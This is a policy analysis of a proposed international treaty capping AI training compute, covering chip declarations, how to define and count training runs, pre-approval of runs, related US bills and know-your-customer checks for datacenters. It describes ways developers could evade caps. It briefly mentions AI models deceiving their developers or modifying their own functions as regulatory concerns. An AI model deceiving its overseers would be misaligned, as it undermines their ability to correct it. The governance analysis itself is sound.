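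The schedule's weakness is that it is public. The owner of a 9,000-chip cluster would know on the first day that no declaration was due for at least 40 days. At eight chips per server, the cluster has 1,125 machines, which a few crews with lorries could disperse in that time. A government that wanted to cheat could do the same with police protection.

Requiring owners to declare their chips before moving them would reduce the problem. Governments could freeze transfers and require owners of every size to file serial numbers in the first days, then carry out only the inspections and relocations in stages. An owner could still lie, but would have to do so before knowing which records the authority held. The rushed filings would contain many errors, but that is a smaller problem than 40 days of unrecorded removals.

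### Earlier declarations of weapons

States have declared their existing stocks of weapons to one another before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty named 70 existing ships that they could keep and listed the tonnage of each. Navies had to disable most surplus ships within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen.

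Even with so few ships to count, the delegates argued over which ones already existed. The Americans wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that they considered unfinished and the Japanese considered complete. Japan kept it, and in return the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. AI negotiators would face the same kind of dispute on a larger scale, over the millions of chips that companies have bought but not yet switched on.

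The naval treaty had no inspectors. Foreign navies could count battleships from the shore but could not easily weigh them. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and the British learned that it was well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers. Similarly, outsiders can see a datacenter and estimate its power use, but they need access to count the chips.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to Article V because it combines declarations with inspections. Each state must declare the location and quantity of its chemical weapons within 30 days after the convention takes effect for that state. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, more than nine-tenths of it in Russia and the United States.

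| | Washington Naval Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | 70 capital ships retained | 72,304 tonnes of agent | About 50 million H100-equivalents |
| Who held it | Five navies | Eight governments | Mostly private companies |
| Time to declare | Ships listed in the treaty | 30 days | 120 days |
| What happens to it | Listed ships stay in service; most others scrapped in 18 months | Destroyed in 26 years; original limit 10 | Stays in use under monitoring |
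| International inspectors | No | Yes | Yes |

The short deadline for chemical weapons was realistic because governments owned the weapons and mostly kept them in guarded depots. Article V allows four times as long, but officials would first have to find out which chips thousands of private owners had bought. States took until 2023 to destroy their chemical weapons, but nobody would have to destroy the AI chips, and most would stay in the same racks.

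Some of the first chemical declarations were wrong. Libya joined in 2004, and after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011 the new government declared mustard-gas shells that the old one had concealed. Albania seems to have made an honest mistake. In 2002, eight years after ratifying the convention, it found about 16 tonnes of chemical agents in a forgotten bunker, or 0.02% of the world's declared total. The same share of today's AI chips would be about 11,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed MIRI's cap in roughly two days.

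## What counts as one training run, and how the cap is set

A complete register of chips shows how much computation is possible, but the cap applies to each training run. A developer free to decide where one run ends and the next begins could stay under any cap, so the rules must define a run and specify how to count its FLOP. They must also account for training methods that get more capability from the same computation every year.

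### MIRI's definition and its limits

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". This covers pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns general patterns from huge datasets. It also covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model improves by competing against itself) and large searches for good training settings, if those searches change parameters. Writing a better prompt doesn't count.

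Besides requiring approval above 10^22 FLOP and banning runs above 10^24, the agreement has a third limit, which bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

Post-training is any training after pre-training, including all further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have released the parameters of many of them for anyone to download, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them. The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training is meant to stop people from making these models much more capable. Its wording also covers new models, although Scher and colleagues explain that they intended it for existing ones.

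Under MIRI's counting rule, a run of 10^24 8-bit operations counts as 10^24 operations, with no discount for lower precision. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to measure a model against the AI Act's threshold, also count all operations equally.

An earlier draft treaty co-written by Andrea Miotti, the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, also set its ban at 10^24 FLOP, but it defined FLOP as 32-bit operations and had no rule for converting shorter formats. Developers now do most training in 16 or 8 bits, so a developer could have argued that hardly any of its training counted. The Senate bill S. 2938 avoids a similar loophole by counting "integer or floating-point operations", according to Congress Docket.

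### One developer's year

Suppose a developer spends a year building one model under MIRI's limits. The last column shows how the same work would be counted under the method the Commission wrote for a threshold of 10^25.

| Work | FLOP | MIRI's definition | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 small experiments | 1.0 × 10^24 | 200 runs, none needing approval | Left out |
| An older model writes private training text | 2.0 × 10^23 | Left out as inference | Counted |
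| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^23 | One legal run | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^22 | One legal run | Counted |
| Four later updates | 3.6 × 10^23 | Four legal runs of 9 × 10^22 | Counted |
| **Total** | **2.6 × 10^24** | **No illegal run** | **1.6 × 10^24** |

**Training in stages.** The four updates are legal because MIRI's draft defines post-training as a separate run and has no rule for adding its compute to that of earlier stages. The developer could continue making such updates for years. Inspectors must approve each one and could refuse, but the protection would then depend on their judgement rather than the cap. Inspectors wouldn't review updates below 10^22 FLOP, and a hundred updates of 9 × 10^21 FLOP add up to 9 × 10^23. The European Commission instead counts everything a developer does to a model from the start of the large pre-training run. That rule is better for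 a cap because the danger comes from the finished model, however many stages it took. It still needs a provision for a second company that continues the training, which the Commission handles separately.

In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can be inference, because the model has to attempt each task before it can learn from the score. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. If the model makes 16 attempts at each task and the developer trains it only on the best, the attempts take 32 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used in the update, or 84% of the total. A developer who counted only the updates could do about six times as much reinforcement learning before reaching the cap.

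MIRI's phrase "computational process" probably includes the attempts, but the agreement should say so explicitly. The European Commission asks developers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate text they later discarded. If a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The computation used to train a separate scoring model doesn't count, however large that model is.

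**Learning from another model.** Researchers call this distillation, and it can take very little computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. If the older model in the table has 100 billion active parameters and writes a trillion tokens for the new model to learn from, the writing takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's definition leaves out this computation because the older model's parameters don't change. The Commission counts it, but doesn't count the older model's own training, which may have taken 10^25 FLOP or more.

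This is a serious gap under MIRI's agreement, where dozens of powerful old models remain available as teachers. A developer may use only 10^23 FLOP to improve one of them directly, but could use nearly ten times that to train a new model on its outputs. Counting the teacher's training would close the gap, but it would also make any new model that learned from one of these teachers illegal. The agreement also restricts runs above 10^22 FLOP to methods on an approved list, and the authority could keep distillation off that list.

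**Small experiments.** The Commission doesn't count experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something. This is reasonable for a cap on one model, since the experiments don't change the final model's parameters. MIRI's definition treats each experiment as a run, but one that uses 5 × 10^21 FLOP needs no approval, and 16 H100s can finish it in under four days. The experiments' compute isn't counted toward the large run, even though what the researchers learn may let the developer get far more out of that run.

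**Continual updating.** A model that learns from its users every day has no obvious last run. Suppose the daily updates take 10^20 FLOP. The developer never needs approval if each day counts as a separate run, but if the whole process counts as one run, it reaches 10^22 after 100 days and the 10^23 limit after about 2.7 years, even if the updates only add recent news. A yearly allowance would suit such products better, though a developer could still build up a large total over many years.

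Measurement error also matters more under a ban than under a duty to report. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. A developer who reported 8 × 10^23 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^24, which would be illegal under MIRI's cap.

### Why computation stands in for ability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

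Waiting until a model is trained to see what it can do is risky. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so an authority would then have to watch far smaller clusters. It also couldn't confirm that the developer had deleted every copy, because the parameters of the top open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

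The argument for a cap on training computation needs four premises:

1. Nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do.
2. Models trained with less computation are less capable.
3. Computation spent after training adds little.
4. Dangerous abilities need more computation than the cap allows, and this will stay true.

The claim about prediction is well supported. Developers can forecast benchmark scores from smaller models, and the European Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence that a model is not among the most advanced. But even an accurate overall score is a poor guide to a particular skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167). An authority worried mainly about programming would have picked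 the wrong model if it had used the general index.

Training computation predicts ability reasonably well among models built at the same time with the same methods, and poorly otherwise. OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Its gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training computation. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Scher and Thiergart, who used a computation threshold as an example in 2024, called the size of pre-training only "sometimes" a proxy for risk. MIRI's definition counts post-training, so a developer can't escape the cap by shifting work there, though it can still get a better model from the same total computation.

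The premise that computation after training adds little is the weakest of the four. Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, and they often do better when they run for longer. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Some of this gain comes from reinforcement learning, which counts toward the cap, but some comes from running the models for longer, which doesn't. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of inference may need a large cluster, which would already be monitored. That helps only if the monitors check what models are doing as well as whether anyone is training one.

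The last premise depends on how quickly training methods improve.

### The falling cap

If the computation needed for a given ability falls by the same factor each year, a cap that holds ability constant has to fall with it:

> cap after t years = starting cap ÷ (yearly factor)^t

Scher and colleagues use a factor of three per year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years (10^24 ÷ 9). The limit on unlicensed clusters then becomes too high as well, because sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 80 days to reach the lower cap. To restore the two-year margin, the authority would have to license any cluster of two or more H100s.

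Newer estimates of the factor are mostly higher and vary widely. The table shows what each would require. MIRI's researchers based their cap on the models and methods of August 2025, 16 months ago.

| Yearly factor | Equivalent cap in December 2026 | Cap after two years | Time until the cap falls to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end, Epoch AI) | 4.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.6 years |
| 3 (Scher and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
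| 10 (best guess, Epoch AI) | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2 years |
| 60 (a later MIRI estimate) | 4.3 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 13 months |

The older figure has less support than it once seemed to have. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates under which the necessary computation halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. But one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is about the cost of running models, so it is weak evidence for a claim about training.

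Epoch AI found published estimates for pre-training ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Companies rarely disclose their training computation, benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend, and there is very little public data on post-training.

The highest estimate in the table comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of a range of ability levels, Aaron Scher found the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model. He fitted a line to the models at each level and averaged the slopes, using weights he chose by judgement. One commenter on the paper thought 60× a year was too high and 3× too low.

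The 60-fold figure applies to catching up, in which developers reproduce an ability that some earlier model already had. Distillation reduces the compute this takes. If existing models already have a dangerous ability, the authority should worry about catching up. A slower rate is probably more realistic for an ability that no model has yet, because developers have no model to distill it from.

A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as runs get larger. These were the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and data. According to Epoch AI, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.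 If most progress works like this, developers who can't train larger models will miss many of the gains.

This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but the evidence is limited. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Even if the extrapolation holds, the results imply an improvement of about 2.2-fold a year. The experiments also show how much research MIRI's limits would allow, since the largest used one ten-thousandth of the compute that would require approval.

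### Keeping the cap useful

The simplest way to account for better training methods is to keep lowering the cap. Under MIRI's agreement, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change lasts 30 days unless the governing council extends it. The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* provides for a review at least once a year. If methods improve tenfold a year, the cap could be ten times too high by the next review. S. 2938 would be slower still, because Congress would have to approve any new definition from the Secretary of Energy.

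An authority also needs to know how far to lower the cap. Scher and colleagues propose that it test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether the same computation is producing more ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly estimates progress by comparing models from different dates that were trained with nearly equal computation. But lowering the cap shrinks the range that the authority can observe. If the cap falls tenfold each year, it reaches 10^22 FLOP after two years, and no legal runs remain in that range.

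MIRI's draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient chips. Without these restrictions, Scher and colleagues argue, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. They also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A cap lowered on a fixed schedule would be far too high after a discovery like that.

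Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to delay AI progress by more than a few months. Enforcement might be feasible because few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only hundreds of people are critical. Barnett warns that tracking these people would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. There are early signs of this in programming. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

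The remaining option is to test models' abilities as well as count FLOP. Under MIRI's agreement, the authority can ask for copies of a model during training and pause the run if it finds worrying abilities. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Tests like these could catch a surprisingly capable model partway through training, although the partly trained copy would already exist by then. They are most useful for discovering that the cap is too high before many developers have trained up to it.

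### Medicine, driving and safety research

A low cap would also stop some large runs that pose little danger. MIRI's agreement allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe. An exempt run may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or the developer may get a presumption of approval for a smaller run. The United States or China could veto an exception. The version from If Anyone Builds It requires a two-thirds vote of its executive council.

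The European Commission does not count a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to forecast weather, play chess or transcribe speech as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently. This test is sensible, but nobody can confirm what a model can do until it exists. An authority deciding before training would do better to look at the training data, which MIRI's agreement already entitles it to see. A model trained from scratch on protein sequences or road video is unlikely to learn to write software.

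Some medical systems are harder to classify. A system that reads patients' notes and discusses a diagnosis with a doctor needs broad command of language, and its developer would probably start from a general model. Such a system isn't narrow just because it is used in medicine, and neither is a driving system built on a general model.

Safety research is the most awkward exception. Testing an existing model usually takes little or no training, so it rarely needs an exception. But researchers who want to study how a more capable model might deceive its developers would have to train that model first, and the cap exists to prevent such models. An exception for safety work should therefore cover tests on existing models but not the training of more capable ones.

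## Approval before a run starts

A cap has no effect until someone applies it to a particular run. Under run pre-approval, a developer may not start a training run until a named authority permits it. The permission covers one model and a stated training method, set of chips and amount of computation.

### How it differs from other controls

People often also use "licensing" for weaker or later controls. The simplest is notification, where the developer tells the government about a run and carries on. Executive Order 14110 worked this way. The FRONTIER Act would also require reports from any developer training past 10^26 operations and create an emergency authority. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart".

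A developer's licence covers the company. The holder doesn't need permission for each training run, but the authority can revoke the licence after bad behaviour.

A review before release happens after the model has been trained. Under the U.S. Senate bill S. 5616, the developer would have tested its model and notified a new federal office, which could then open a review and had to finish it within 90 days. The office could prohibit the release if the developer had done too little about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, but it had to explain a refusal. The developer could then ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit. S. 2938 would also require government testing before release, according to Biometric Update.

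| Control | When the authority acts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Before or during training | Nothing by itself |
| Developer's licence | Before the company's first large run | The company |
| Run pre-approval | Before each large run | The run |
| Review before release | After training | The release |

S. 5616 counted a model as deployed only when people outside the developer got access to it. A company could therefore have used a new model for its own research indefinitely without a review. Thieves could also have stolen the model while the office was still deciding. These gaps matter to supporters of a training cap because they think a model could be dangerous before it is released.

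In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects governments to move gradually to pre-approval. Companies would first notify the government of large runs. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators prepare. Eventually regulators would approve particular runs, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

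### One run, from application to final count

Suppose a company wants to train a translation model with 20 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half of MIRI's cap and fifty times the threshold for requiring approval. The company rents 1,000 H100s in a licensed facility and expects the run to take 11.6 days with the chips at half their peak speed.

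Under the treaty draft that accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the company's government would report the run to the supervising authority before it starts. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of total FLOP. The data can stay with the company, but the authority's staff may examine all of it under supervision, with a log of what they open and safeguards against copying. If they don't get enough access, the authority may refuse the run.

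Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes certifying AI models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. To get what Salvador calls a Training Authorization, the company would also have to supply a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities will develop during training, and proof that agreed safety and security measures are in place.

The reviewers can check the FLOP estimate against the hardware booking. A thousand chips, each running at half of 10^15 FLOP per second for a million seconds (about 12 days), would also perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the company had booked the same chips for 30 days, the reviewers would ask what the other 18 days were for. They would also read the code and sample the data. A translation model needs text in many languages, so they would ask the company to explain a dataset full of computer programs.

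The authority then permits the run, refuses it or asks for more documents. Because training rarely goes exactly to plan, the authority also approves a set of small changes when it permits a run, and the company reports each one as it happens. These might include making smaller adjustments to the parameters at each step, or restarting from a saved copy after a fault. They presumably wouldn't include training on another 2 trillion tokens of data, which would raise the total compute to 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

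During training, the authority may ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and afterwards for the finished model. Each copy takes up only 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so handing it over is easier than testing it in time. If testers needed a week to examine a copy from the fourth day, the run would be almost over by the time they reported. The treaty draft leaves such details to an annex. A sensible permit would pause training at set points, perhaps a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, until the tests are finished.

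The authority can order a pause if the tests reveal worrying abilities. For example, if the half-trained translation model turns out to be unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software, the authority could stop this run, or every run of the same kind, until it considers them safe to continue. Other companies might then have to stop because of one developer's test results. The draft sets no time limit on a pause.

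The draft doesn't say how to close a run, but the authority would need a final FLOP count. Suppose a fault on the eighth day destroys six hours of work. Repeating it takes about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP and brings the total to 5.11 × 10^23. The repeated work adds nothing to the model, so the company might ask the authority to leave it out of the count. But if the authority agreed, a dishonest developer could label extra training as repetition. Counting everything and approving a small margin in advance is safer. If the authority added up all the training a model ever receives, as the European Commission does, this model would have 4.89 × 10^23 FLOP left for later updates.

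### When the authority doesn't answer

Under the draft treaty, an application is approved automatically if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The authority can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs longer. A government that finds the delay excessive may appeal to the authority's director or executive council. An attentive authority can therefore always prevent automatic approval, but a neglected application could still go through. An understaffed office might lose one, or a government might file 300 on the same day to hide the important one.

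American medicines law once had a similar rule. In 1937 a new liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and Congress responded with a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse a new drug. If the agency did nothing, the manufacturer could start selling. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept replying that the evidence was incomplete, and each reply restarted the 60 days. The company withdrew its application after doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Even so, seventeen affected babies were born in the United States, where the company had already handed out trial supplies. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve each new drug explicitly.

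Kelsey's letters served the same purpose as the treaty draft's extension notices. They worked because she resisted months of pressure from the company, and a safeguard that depends on one official's resistance is fragile.

Scher and colleagues require actual approval from the coalition's authorities. Inspectors would also check that each run uses only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be grounds for stopping the run and evidence that someone had done prohibited research. With the list, inspectors have a narrower question to answer than whether a model will be safe. They can compare the translation company's code with the list, and standard training methods should pass. But a harmless new method has to wait until somebody adds it.

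The United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, and the agreement supports each country's own efforts to verify compliance. The strictest way to combine explicit approval with independent verification would be to station one American and one Chinese inspector at the site. Both would have to approve each run in writing, so a run could not start if either inspector failed to respond.

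Automatic approval could let a dangerous run through, while double approval could block harmless ones. Anyone who accepts the case for a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP already considers letting a dangerous run through much worse, so explicit approval suits such a regime better. A deadline is still useful, but if it passes without a decision, the file should go to a senior official who has to decide, instead of being approved automatically.

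A veto could make the two governments trust the system more. Chinese officials who suspected that an American translation model had a military purpose could refuse to approve the run, without having to rely on American assurances or the judgement of international staff. But an inspector could also block a run to protect a company at home or to retaliate for a new tariff, and the other side would probably respond by blocking runs too. If developers could no longer get ordinary runs approved, their governments would have a stronger reason to let them train in secret.

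Written reasons for a refusal would help the governments tell a technical objection from a political one, particularly if inspectors could refuse only on a short list of grounds. An appeal to the council would help less, because the same two countries would sit on it.

Drafters can also overlook the possibility that a review will run past its deadline. Senator Warner's bill, for example, gives the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release, but King & Spalding point out that it doesn't specify what happens if testing is unfinished when the 21 days end.

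### The pause and charters in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill, S. 5493, would instead stop the largest runs first and set up the permission system afterwards. It would pause advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff, rules and, as Sanders and Casar describe it, a process for reviewing models.

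That gives the pause no fixed end. A Congress that refused to fund the department, or a president who left its posts empty, could prolong it for years. The department could also end it early by rushing out weak rules.

After the pause, companies would need a charter, which works like a developer's licence. Roll Call mentions final approval only for public deployment. Companies would also have to file plans before development, and if the department's rules made them wait until it had accepted those plans, this would be close to prior approval of training runs.

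The translation company's run would escape the pause because it is a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold. It might still violate another part of the bill, which prohibits systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, starting with the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the bill closes the gap in S. 5616 by counting internal use as deployment.

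Reason raises the serious objection that this would outlaw AI already in use, because the sponsors' press release says current models can automate research and hack into computers. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but a ban on possessing such systems would go much further than a pause on new training.

Under the list, a developer could also break the law unknowingly. A company can count its FLOP as it trains, but it may not discover that a model can deceive people until it has built the model, when possessing it is already illegal. The sponsors do expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer might get a chance to fix the model. Approval of each run would protect an honest developer better, because the company could show that it had told the authority its plans and followed the agreed conditions.

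### Aircraft and medicines as models

Salvador's Training Authorization is the first stage of a longer process. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator writes a list of requirements for legal deployment and the company plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the company receives a document stating how it may deploy the model and what safety measures must continue.

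*Certified Safe* bases its case partly on aviation's record. American commercial airlines operate more than ten million flights a year, and they had two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024. But that count excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing. An AI authority could easily come to depend on developers in the same way, since they employ most of the people who understand large training runs.

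Salvador also expects enforcement problems, because a company might secretly use an uncertified model internally. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to deploy, or reliable experiments to test each one. A compute threshold may also cover harmless models, and the paperwork could slow the industry.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They argue that the approach used for medicines would fit frontier AI badly if it were simply copied, because regulators would struggle to define the product and don't know what harms to expect. They add that some risks could spread from one system or user to others, and that many companies may take part in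 building and using a model. They think better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems.

A training run is easier to define than an AI product because the authority can list its start date, chips, dataset and program in a permit. Uncertainty about harm is a bigger problem for run approval than for release approval, because there is no finished model to test before a run. The FDA, by contrast, decides whether to approve a drug after trials in patients.

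### Judging a model that does not exist

Asking reviewers for a safety decision before a run starts may seem pointless because, as Scher and colleagues themselves emphasize, nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities. Reviewers could end up approving runs automatically or refusing them arbitrarily.

Before training, reviewers can still find out how large the run is, whether its methods are familiar, what data it uses and how well the company protects the model from theft. The decision then depends on whether the run resembles earlier ones that turned out to be harmless. Reviewers have plenty of comparisons for the translation model, since developers have already trained dozens of larger models. Salvador's forecasts help later in the run. If a checkpoint is much more capable than the company predicted, the testers have a reason to stop training even if they haven't found a specific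 danger.

This reply works well under a low cap but poorly under a high one. Reviewers considering the largest run in history would have nothing comparable to examine. Their approval would mean the company had taken the agreed precautions, but they would have little basis for calling the model safe.

### Delay and secrecy

Belfield considers the burden of approval small. Only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and they do so once or twice a year. They already assess risks when planning each run, so sharing the assessment with a regulator adds little work.

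He is thinking of runs of around 10^26 FLOP, and the argument is much weaker near MIRI's lower threshold. The same 1,000 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in under six hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, such a run costs about $11,000, and it would require an application with all its code and possibly a month's wait. Universities and small companies might want to do dozens of these runs a year. For the translation company, a 30-day review would take more than twice as long as the training. The company could avoid paying for idle chips by renting them after getting permission, but its engineers and customers would still have to wait.

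Authorities could reduce the delay by approving a recipe once and letting developers repeat it with limited changes. Each repeat would still need a FLOP count and a check that the data hadn't changed much. This would suit routine work, though a series of small changes could turn an approved recipe into something new.

The harm from disclosure is harder to prevent. A developer's training code may contain methods that took years to find, and under the treaty draft it would go to an international authority. The draft requires strong security and forbids the authority from sharing details of a declared run unless it finds a violation, in which case every party to the treaty receives enough information to judge what happened. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and Salvador recommends securing the regulator's information and personnel.

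Besides threatening profits, a leak of better training code would let a secret developer get more ability from the same chips. One office holding every company's code would be an obvious target for spies, so it would be safer for inspectors to read the code on the company's premises and take nothing away, which is how the draft treats data. The approved list also reduces the harm a leak could do, because a run that uses only familiar methods involves fewer secrets. The checkpoints need the same protection as the code, since a 40-gigabyte copy fits on a cheap memory stick.

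### What an operator can check against the cap

The datacenter's operator can do part of the work without judging safety. It knows how many chips the translation company has booked and for how long, so it can calculate the most computation those chips could perform.

At full 16-bit speed, 1,000 H100s can do 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP in the planned 11.6 days, just under the cap of 10^24. At full 8-bit speed they can do nearly twice the cap, so the booking alone can't prove that the run will be legal. To rule out a violation in either format, the operator would have to limit the booking to less than six days. If the chips ran at half of full 16-bit speed, the company would then finish only half its training. The operator needs to measure the work the chips actually do, or the authority has to accept some uncertainty.

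With accurate readings, the operator can stop a job when its running total of compute reaches the figure approved in the permit. It can also refuse to start a job above 10^22 FLOP that has no permit. These checks take little effort, and an inspector can repeat the calculation.

The authority has to decide questions that the numbers alone can't settle: whether a method belongs on the approved list, whether a medical model deserves an exception and whether a checkpoint's abilities are alarming. It may also have to decide whether two jobs are parts of one run. An operator can add up the FLOP of jobs in its own building, but if the translation company trains the first half of a run there and the second half with another provider, each operator sees only 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

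## Customer checks for each large job

To catch a training run split among several providers, operators need to know who controls each customer, what each large job is and what the same people are running elsewhere. Researchers borrowed the idea for these checks from banking.

### How banks check customers

When a restaurant company opens an account with an American bank, the Bank Secrecy Act and later laws require the bank to verify the company's identity and find its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. US rules generally count anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The bank also assesses the customer's risk, investigates high-risk customers more thoroughly and keeps watching the account. If a restaurant that normally deposits $4,000 a night starts sending large sums abroad, the bank may have to report this to the Treasury's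 Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

In banking, these know-your-customer (KYC) checks worked badly until regulators enforced them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recounts that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks filed many more reports, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported. The checks are also expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

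### Why identity is not enough

The translation company from the earlier example could give the operator correct names and addresses and still use the chips for something it didn't declare. Its directors are real people, its owners are known, and it appears on no sanctions list. It books 1,000 H100s for 30 days and tells the operator it will use them to run its existing model for customers, which needs no approval. It then trains a new model instead. With the chips at half their peak speed, the run passes MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP on the 24th day.

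A research team inside a large company could start the run on the company's account without the directors knowing, and a more thorough investigation of the shareholders would not reveal it.

Banks have an easier task because they can see the amount of each payment and usually where it goes. A datacenter operator's records of chips and hours don't show whether a job is training or inference. The operator therefore needs a workload check to establish what each job is and how large it is. It also needs the identity check, because a running total is useless without knowing which customer it belongs to.

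### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require KYC checks for customers who rent very large amounts of computing. They suggested starting at about the scale of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that cost an estimated $50 million to train. Customers far below that scale would not face the full checks.

A customer near the threshold would have to supply its registration documents, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of how it planned to use the chips. The operator would verify these details against government registers. It would also ask about anyone the customer planned to sublet the chips to, keep records, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile set by the government. One warning sign would be a request for much more computing than today's leading models need.

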